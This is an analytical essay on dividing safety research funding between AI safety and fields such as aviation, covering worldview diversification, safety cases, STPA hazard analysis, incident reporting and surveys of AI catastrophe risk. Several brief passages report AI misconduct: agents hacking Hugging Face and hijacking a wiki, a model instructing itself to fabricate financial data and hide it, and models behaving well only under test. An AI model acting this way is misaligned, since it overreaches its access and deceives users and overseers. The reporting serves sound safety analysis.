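The calculation above assumes that a funder can measure both fields on one scale. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written when he ran Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky explained why he doubted this. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morality or the right way to handle uncertainty, and are often hard to separate.

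His clearest example compared GiveWell's top charity with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated that the charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns seemed to produce the equivalent of a year of hen life for about 1 cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of hen life matters as much as a year of human life, and none if hens do not matter. Very few beliefs about how much hens matter would make the two equally good. The comparison between AI safety and aviation depends in a similar way on how much weight a funder gives to people who are not yet born.

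A funder could give everything to the most promising worldview. Karnofsky argued that a funder should instead spread the money when several worldviews are highly plausible and returns fall steeply within each. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which offers five times as much good per dollar as each of the others. If an equal share of the budget does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, spreading the money produces 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving it all to the best worldview produces 5 × 2 = 10. With these figures, concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument for spreading.

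He offered a separate argument for worldviews whose results nobody can compare. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that anyone who ended up with far more money than the others would spend some of it on the others' causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else gains enormously by theirs. This argument still works when supporters of one worldview claim it is a million times more important, because it doesn't involve multiplying that claim by a probability. It is also the argument a committed longtermist has the most reason to reject, since half of an astronomically large good is a great deal to give up.

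Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the organisation now applies these ideas. It recognises four worldviews, which emphasise global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. It generally divides money according to how credible each worldview seems, without using a precise formula or converting their results into a common unit. Coefficient Giving admits that this approach will fail to do the most good by any single standard. It also thinks small donors can reasonably concentrate on one area, and Karnofsky thought diversification made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year.

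Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field has grown quickly, from $168 million committed in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. According to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), it also approved over $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals. In July 2026, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, though it called the increase a one-off surge.

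Coefficient Giving does use a common scale within its health worldview. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) compares the minimum return each organisation requires from a grant. On GiveWell's scale, GiveWell had lowered its minimum from 8 to 6, while Coefficient Giving's new minimum was roughly 4.5. A dollar would do more good if moved from Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants to GiveWell's weakest, so Coefficient Giving planned to move money until the two minimums were about equal. This applies the reasoning from the example of fields A and B to projects whose results people can estimate in the same units.

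None of this does much to support aviation research. Supporters of the established fields share the health worldview's preference for evidence and measurable results, but Coefficient Giving's new minimum for health grants is a year of healthy life saved for about $100. Even lavatory fire extinguishers cost roughly 350 times as much for the same benefit. A funder who sets aside a share of the budget for measured results, and can spend it anywhere in the world, should spend it on vaccines and bednets. Aviation or structural research would be a better use of that share only for a funder with some reason to favour it, such as a government responsible for its own citizens' safety.

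### Trading between worldviews

Sempere (2023) found in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year can miss changes that would be better for every cause.

Suppose a funder has one budget for AI safety and another for health. In the first year, good AI projects are scarce, and the last $10 million of the AI budget buys 1 unit of safety. The same $10 million would have saved 2,500 lives through a health programme that went unfunded. In the second year, the last $10 million of the health budget saves 1,500 lives, while an unfunded AI project would have bought 3 units of safety. Moving $10 million to health in the first year and $10 million to AI in the second would have saved 1,000 more lives and bought 2 more units of safety, which is better however many lives a unit of safety is worth.

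Sempere considers letting representatives of each worldview trade, but dislikes this because the exchange rate would depend on how well each side bargained. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of work in different areas and equalise returns across them, though he concedes that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

In the comments on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, one reader attributes the problem to fixing the amount for each year. A funder with a single worldview would have the same problem, and could solve it by saving in bad years and borrowing in good ones. The reader also defends keeping the budgets separate. If AI grantmakers became more alarmed every year, they could keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and promising to repay it when they were less worried. They may never be less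 worried, and the separate budget exists to protect animal work in case they are wrong. Another reader says organisations could hardly function if their cause received $100 million one year, $20 million the next and $300 million the year after. Sempere agrees, and suggests moving money only every few years.

These replies support separate budgets with some trade between them. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a formal theory of this kind, in which each moral theory's representative receives resources in proportion to that theory's credibility and can trade and make contracts. For AI safety and aviation, the obvious contract is a loan. AI safety research may be most valuable before very capable systems arrive, whereas aviation safety research will be useful for as long as people fly, so the AI side could spend more now and repay it later. The aviation side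 should ask for a fixed repayment date, because the AI side might never feel safe enough to start repaying.

### Two ways to dislike risk

Some funders would divide the money because they dislike risk. The right choice for them depends on whether they fear that their grants will achieve nothing or fear the worst outcomes for the world.

Consider a funder who dreads achieving nothing and scores each result by the square root of the number of lives saved, so that saving four times as many people counts only twice as much. Suppose the whole budget would certainly save 100 lives through proven work. Spent on AI safety, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 100 million. The AI work saves 100,000 lives on average, a thousand times as many, but the scores are equal:

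Proven work: √100 = 10

AI safety: √100,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10

If the chance of success is proportional to the money spent, this funder does best by dividing the budget. Spending a quarter of it on proven work saves 25 lives and scores 5. Spending the rest on AI safety scores 7.5. The total is about 12.5, which is higher than the score from spending the whole budget on either one.

Another funder might value outcomes by the square root of the number of people alive in the world. Each death then matters more when fewer people are left, so for a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity, each expected death prevented counts about 1.8 times as much as a life saved in ordinary times. This funder would prefer AI research that saves 600 lives on average by lowering the risk of such a catastrophe to aviation research certain to save 1,000. If the AI research might also speed up the development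 of dangerous systems, the same caution is a reason to avoid it.

Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving both argue that philanthropists should not be guided by the fear of achieving nothing. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a foundation whose grants fail suffers nothing comparable. The people a grant might save are also no better off because the funder is certain it saved somebody. However, Karnofsky gives a practical reason for spreading grants over several long shots. The failure of one long shot is little evidence about the funder's judgement, but if grants to ten very different causes all fail, the funder has some evidence that its judgement was bad.

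### Money that cannot move

US law prevents officials from moving much of the money for aviation research to AI safety. Since fiscal year 2019, it has required at least 70 per cent of the FAA's research, engineering and development account to go to safety projects. GAO reports that the account grew from $191 million in 2019 to $280 million in 2024. In 2024 the FAA counted 74 per cent of it as safety research, about $11 million more than the minimum. The rule would have let officials move that $11 million only to other aviation research, and Congress sets the amount for each programme.

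The rule is less strict than it sounds because it does not cover the two other accounts that fund FAA research, which together provided about $241 million in 2024. GAO also notes that the law let the FAA decide what counts as safety. Officials counted a quarter of the money for one programme, on aircraft technologies and fuels, as safety spending without analysing its projects in detail.

Another barrier is that the law reserves much of the FAA's funding for aviation. Much of the agency's budget, including money for research, comes from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which Congress created in 1970. Passengers and airlines pay into the fund through taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel. Cost-benefit analysis does not remove these barriers. Federal agencies use it mainly to choose between versions of a proposed rule or project. Even if an analyst at the Department of Transportation found that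 AI research did ten times as much good as research on icing, the department could not transfer the money.

Congress could divide research money between AI safety and established safety fields through legislation. But one of its subcommittees drafts the budget for transport and another drafts the budget for most general science agencies, so the two kinds of research seldom compete directly. Agencies with broad remits face the choice more directly. NIST, the federal standards laboratory, investigates building collapses and tests AI systems, and the National Science Foundation supports research in structural engineering and in AI safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity devoted to engineering safety, has paid for research on both established technologies and AI. Boeing does not face this choice, because its safety engineers work on its own aircraft. New foundations that have not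 chosen a subject and donors with no prior commitments do face it.

### An engineer's choice

An aerospace or structural engineer deciding where to work can't divide time as easily as a foundation can divide money. A foundation can give a sixth of its money to one field, but an engineer who spends a sixth of each week on AI safety may never become good at it. Unlike money, the engineer's skills also lose some of their value when moved to another field.

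Suppose an engineer has 20 working years left and would need 2 of them to retrain for AI safety. The engineer would then be half as productive as a typical AI safety researcher, because much of their expertise would no longer apply. Let a year of the typical researcher's work be worth k times a year of the engineer's present work. Measured in years of the engineer's present work, staying is worth 20 and moving is worth 18 × 0.5 × k, or 9k. Moving is better if k is more than about 2.2.

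That threshold for k falls to 0.44 if the employer would replace the engineer with someone 80 per cent as good, because staying then adds only 4 units over the 20 years. This assumes that the AI safety job would otherwise stay empty. The threshold rises if AI safety research will matter only for the next five years, because the engineer then has just three productive years there, worth 1.5k. In that case, moving is better only if k exceeds 2.7 when the employer would find that replacement, or 13 when nobody would replace the engineer.

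Personal fit, meaning how good someone would be at a particular job, can therefore matter as much as the choice of field. It also varies within each profession. An engineer who certifies flight software already knows how to look for design errors in a system too complicated to test completely, and might need only months of retraining to work on AI safety, while a specialist in concrete might need years. The concrete specialist may also be hard to replace, as one of the few people who can tell which of a city's older buildings would collapse in an earthquake.

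An engineer can try AI safety work before resigning, by taking a part-time course or spending a few months on a small AI project. Funding this trial could cost much less than funding a full career change. Some engineers may need shorter retraining because AI developers could use these engineers' existing methods.

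## The case for research that applies established safety engineering to AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that civil engineers do not speak of "building bridges that don't fall down", because they take it for granted that a bridge should stay up. Russell wants AI researchers to treat safety as part of their ordinary work in the same way. If established safety methods can help them do so, some research serves both AI safety and the older fields, and funding it partly avoids the choice between them.

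In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell described how engineers might prove that an air traffic control program never lets aircraft collide. They would write a cautious mathematical description of the physical world, with limits on how fast an aircraft can accelerate, and prove a theorem about the program and the aircraft together. The theorem would hold for real aircraft that stay within these limits. Russell conceded that such proofs may be impossible for a program that can rewrite itself, because nobody can check every program it might become.

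### Safety cases

Engineers can rarely prove that a whole system is safe, so in many industries they write a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

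A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a company wants to release an AI model as a customer service assistant and claims the model cannot break into other companies' computers. The evidence is that testers gave the model 200 easy hacking exercises and it failed them all. The argument is that a model that cannot do the easy exercises cannot carry out a real attack, which is harder.

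A reviewer can then question each step. The exercises may not be easier than a real attack, the model may perform worse in tests than in use, or customers may connect it to tools that the testers never tried. Even if none of these problems exists, 200 failures in a row show only that the model probably succeeds in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of attempts (3 ÷ 200, at 95 per cent confidence). To support a figure of one in a billion in this way, testers would need 3 billion attempts without a success.

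The UK AI Security Institute relied on similar reasoning when it began planning research on safety cases. It thought that existing models lacked the abilities needed for the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of ability were enough. More capable models need other arguments. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer could no longer argue that models like those are unable to hack.

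Safety cases have moved quickly from research papers into company procedures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. *Safety Cases*, a paper for AISI by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argued that such cases could help decision-makers judge AI systems, but listed open questions about how to write them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it reviewed safety cases before releasing models that had reached certain levels of dangerous ability, and would extend these reviews to large-scale internal use.

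A year later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover using or releasing a model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that a model needed a safety review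 before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi thought OpenAI's plan would be far better than current practice if fully carried out, but he did not know whether it would be enough. One weakness is that the managers who can veto a run work for the company that wants it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer also has to satisfy a regulator.

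Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because they already assumed it was safe.

### Finding hazards in the whole system

The Nimrod case failed because its writers overlooked a hazard. AI companies could make the same mistake. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. He proposes using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It is based on the observation that parts that each work as designed can still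 interact in ways that cause an accident.

Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it when it is wrong, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

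For example, suppose an engineer on call can pause the training of an AI model when a monitor raises an alarm. The engineer might fail to pause it after too many false alarms, pause it too late because the alarm came at night, or restart it before anyone has found the cause. Under OpenAI's guidelines, IT之家 reports, training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm within a set time, which would address some of these failures. An analyst would then ask what happens if the monitor never raises the alarm.

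Mylius applied the four steps of STPA to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, where the loss to prevent was a leak of confidential code. He found causes that less systematic methods might miss. This shows that people can use STPA on such systems, but it does not measure how much safer STPA would make them.

A pilot study at Google gives some idea of the possible return. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services and found several defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good return on less than one year of an engineer's time, although the engineers judged in hindsight what could have been prevented, and the services were ordinary software rather than AI.

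Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) now because it does not require them to understand how a model works inside. For the same reason, they cannot use it to find out whether a model has a hidden goal, only to design a system that limits the damage if the model has one.

### Pooling reports of failures

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team can find dangers before they kill anyone because it has data from many airlines. Aircraft record hundreds of measurements on every flight, and crews file voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses. Since 2007, airlines have contributed this data to a programme that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the FAA and the industry. Analysts remove names and combine the records with data on weather and air traffic. For example, an airline can compare its rate of badly lined-up landings with the industry average, but it cannot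 look up a rival's. The programme's rules forbid using the data to punish anyone. The safety team also uses the data to check whether its remedies have worked.

AI has only parts of an incident-reporting system like aviation's. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and took aviation as a model, relies mainly on press reports, so it misses failures that no outsider noticed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But these laws cover serious events, whereas most aviation reports describe small deviations that hurt nobody.

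OpenAI began publishing reports on some lesser failures in September 2026. An incident can qualify even if it causes no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. One of the first six reports described a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user.

The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes two limits of OpenAI's disclosure scheme. The company's reports do not show how often the misbehaviour occurs, whereas aviation analysts can divide the number of incidents by the number of flights. OpenAI also decides what to disclose. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to reveal it.

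Common rules would help with both problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed international standards for classifying, tracking and reporting incidents, which each government could choose to put into law. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could hold pooled data. Airlines could share records of bad landings without giving away many commercial secrets, but AI companies may be more reluctant to share because a record of how a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it.

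### Certifying machine learning in aircraft

Aviation also needs help from AI researchers. The usual check on how developers wrote flight software includes tracing its code back to written requirements. This check works badly for a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. They then test the trained model on data it has not seen, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version they tested. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover systems that assist people or work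 alongside them, but not yet more autonomous ones.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed once it enters service from AI that continues to learn. A system that continues to learn is harder to approve because the version in flight may differ from the one engineers tested. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses and gain experience before approving more demanding ones.

Work on a collision-avoidance system for drones shows how research can serve both fields. Its designers wanted to replace an instruction table of more than 2 gigabytes with neural networks of less than 3 megabytes. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues built a program that could check such a network over a whole range of inputs instead of testing examples one at a time. It proved that networks had some of the required properties and found situations that violated others. This is close to the kind of proof Russell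 had described, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons, far fewer than a modern language model.

The approach also depends on the system having a narrow job. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first define the system's boundary and the conditions in which it will operate. Long argues that it is unclear how to apply their methods to highly capable AI, or whether they would work. A network that recognises runways can be approved for clear daylight and a certain distance from the airport, but people use a general AI agent for almost anything. An agent that can write and run programs can also change its own surroundings, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

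### Whether there is a second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), admire aviation safety but doubt that its methods can make superintelligent AI safe. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on the book's website, describes how investigators traced an engine failure to a fatigue crack in one fan blade, which had broken after 32,636 flight cycles. They knew which alloy the blade was made of and where the stresses on it should be greatest, and they found similar cracks in other blades.

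AI developers cannot investigate a failure in this way, because they train their systems instead of designing each part and understand little of what happens inside them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that humanity gets only one real attempt. Airlines could replace the cracked blades, but nobody would be left to correct the design of an AI system that had killed everyone. They conclude that no engineers, however careful, can build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods.

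*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, examines failures of AI systems already in use and argues that many of the causes lie in how people and organisations build and use them. Companies could learn from one another's failures, as they have in aviation. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. NTSB investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, that the human driver was looking at a phone, and that Uber had done too little to prevent such inattention.

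Developers have learned from failures of more advanced systems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Raji and Dobbe's side can count this as learning from a survivable failure. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the next failure the tests miss might come from a model nobody can switch off.

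The dispute depends on whether weaker and stronger systems fail for the same reasons. Ignored alarms and rushed managers will probably remain causes of failure however capable AI becomes, and established methods deal with both well. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI companies to adopt the layers of protection found at nuclear plants and busy airports. Such layers give less protection against a system that can recognise a test and behave well only during it.

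Yudkowsky and Soares, however, doubt that any current technical approach to AI safety would work in time, and they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. If they are right, a funder has little reason to move the money to other technical AI safety research.

### Grants that count for both fields

Much of this research belongs in only one field's budget. Aviation already has safety cases, the hazard analysis method STPA and pooled incident data, so a grant to adapt them for AI mainly benefits AI safety. A grant counts toward both budgets when it funds work on a problem that both fields still have. Studies of why people ignore alarms or trust automation too much qualify, as do methods for checking neural networks if they help certify aircraft and might extend to larger models. Testing runway barriers and searching language models for hidden goals don't qualify, because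 each helps only one field.

Suppose a joint grant does 70 per cent as much for AI safety as the best AI safety grant, and 60 per cent as much for aviation as the best aviation grant. A funder who would otherwise divide the money equally should choose the joint grant, because an equal split achieves only 50 per cent in each field. This is true regardless of how much the funder values one field relative to the other.

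A funder who could give everything to the better field should choose the joint grant only if the best grants in the two fields do fairly similar amounts of good. With these figures, the best aviation grant has to do between 0.5 and 1.75 times as much good as the best AI grant. If the best AI grant does 1,000 times as much good as the best aviation grant, the joint grant is worth choosing only if it achieves at least 99.94 per cent as much for AI safety as the best AI grant. Joint research therefore appeals most to funders who already want to support both fields.

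The overlap also appears to be small, although funders do not usually report it separately. In 2018 the University of York began a £12 million programme, supported by Lloyd's Register Foundation, on assuring the safety of robots and autonomous systems. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, awarded $10.9 million for research on the safety of systems that learn. The 2023 award equals about 3 per cent of what Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed to its AI safety work in 2025, and about 4 per cent of the FAA's research budget for 2026. Other relevant grants carry different labels, so the true overlap is larger than these two programmes. Even so, a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars would probably run out of good joint projects and still have to divide most of the money between the fields.

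## How reliable the estimates of AI catastrophe are

How much research money should go to AI safety depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Jones starts from a risk of 1 per cent, and Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's 10 per cent a century, but neither number is a measurement. Several groups have tried to find a better estimate by asking AI researchers or unusually good forecasters.

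### Surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The most quoted question is how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered in 2023, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

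The group collected answers for its latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The rise in the median doesn't necessarily reflect a large change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a few different answers can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. Across the question's three wordings, only 51 per cent of respondents gave an answer of 10 per cent or more.

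AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to take its survey, and about a tenth of them replied. Those who replied may be more or less worried about AI than those who did not. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish fewer papers than they used to. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are.

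In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a tournament lasting several months in which AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, tried to change each other's minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of that. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Few people changed their minds, although FRI offered money for persuading others.

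In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by then. People may therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

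The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 per cent chance, and the median expert 62 per cent. So superforecasters' low estimates of extinction do not seem to come from a general belief that AI will be harmless.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
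| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Some well-known researchers give higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down. Averaging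 these numbers would be meaningless because they cover different periods and conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

### How wording moves the answers

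The estimates depend heavily on how disaster is defined. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the probability of AI causing human extinction at 3 per cent, but the probability of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 12 per cent. The superforecasters' estimates for the same two outcomes were 0.38 and 2.13 per cent.

Lower thresholds for catastrophe produce more alarming results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people or cost $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

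The wording of a question can change a forecast even when the event seems to be the same. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap between the median dates in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years. In the latest edition the gap was still 56 years, with 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. If wording can change the dates this much, it can probably change estimates of the probability of extinction too.

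Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several reasons, including that people chose to attend and that the organisers added "unimpeded" to the question.

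Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for framing its question around extinction. Some evidence suggests that the framing matters. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk, Portfolio reports. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since somebody can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fake videos. But a funder who saw only one of the surveys would get a poor idea of what AI researchers think.

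Reports can also misstate what forecasters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts what percentage of panellists would later say that a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030 came closest to what had happened. Their average answer was 23 per cent, which FRI reported as the chance experts gave to rapid progress. FRI corrected the report after a critic objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

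These questions don't specify how much safety work people will do, which is their most awkward gap for a funder. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk would be 10 per cent without further safety research and 5 per cent with the research they expect. They could honestly give AI Impacts either number. A funder needs to know the difference between the two, and how much of it depends on new money. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the problem is worse for AI than for climate change, where analysts can describe a world without any effort to cut emissions. AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions.

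### The forecasters' record

Some of the people who estimated the risk of extinction have also made forecasts about AI that, unlike those estimates, can be checked. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI ability.

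The AI Impacts surveys show a similar drift. In 2016, researchers thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. The date moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Good forecasters revise their estimates, but repeated changes in the same direction suggest that the researchers reacted too slowly to earlier evidence.

Forecasts of AI progress can go out of date within weeks. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR, which makes these measurements, added a new Anthropic model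 before the survey closed.

This record gives some reason to distrust the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, but not enough to settle whether to believe them or the experts. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, and FRI's panel thinks that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. However, a forecaster who misjudged how soon AI would do difficult mathematics could still be right that it will not kill everyone. When FRI scored the tournament's early questions, it found no clear link between people's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

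### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think public policy should not rely on these probabilities at all. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can use these to predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI, or lose control of it if they do.

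A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Physicists can calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies decide, and no accepted theory predicts those.

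A forecaster can exaggerate tiny risks enormously and still keep an excellent record, so past successes are not a good reason to trust their estimates of such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that they never report less than 1 per cent, even when the true figure is one in a million. Very rare events hardly affect an average score, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, or about a trillion under another common scoring rule.

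They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Published medians can also become starting points for later forecasts. Kauk found an extreme case of this when he put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent, their answers varied much less than people's, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasts. He concludes that the models were probably repeating what people had written.

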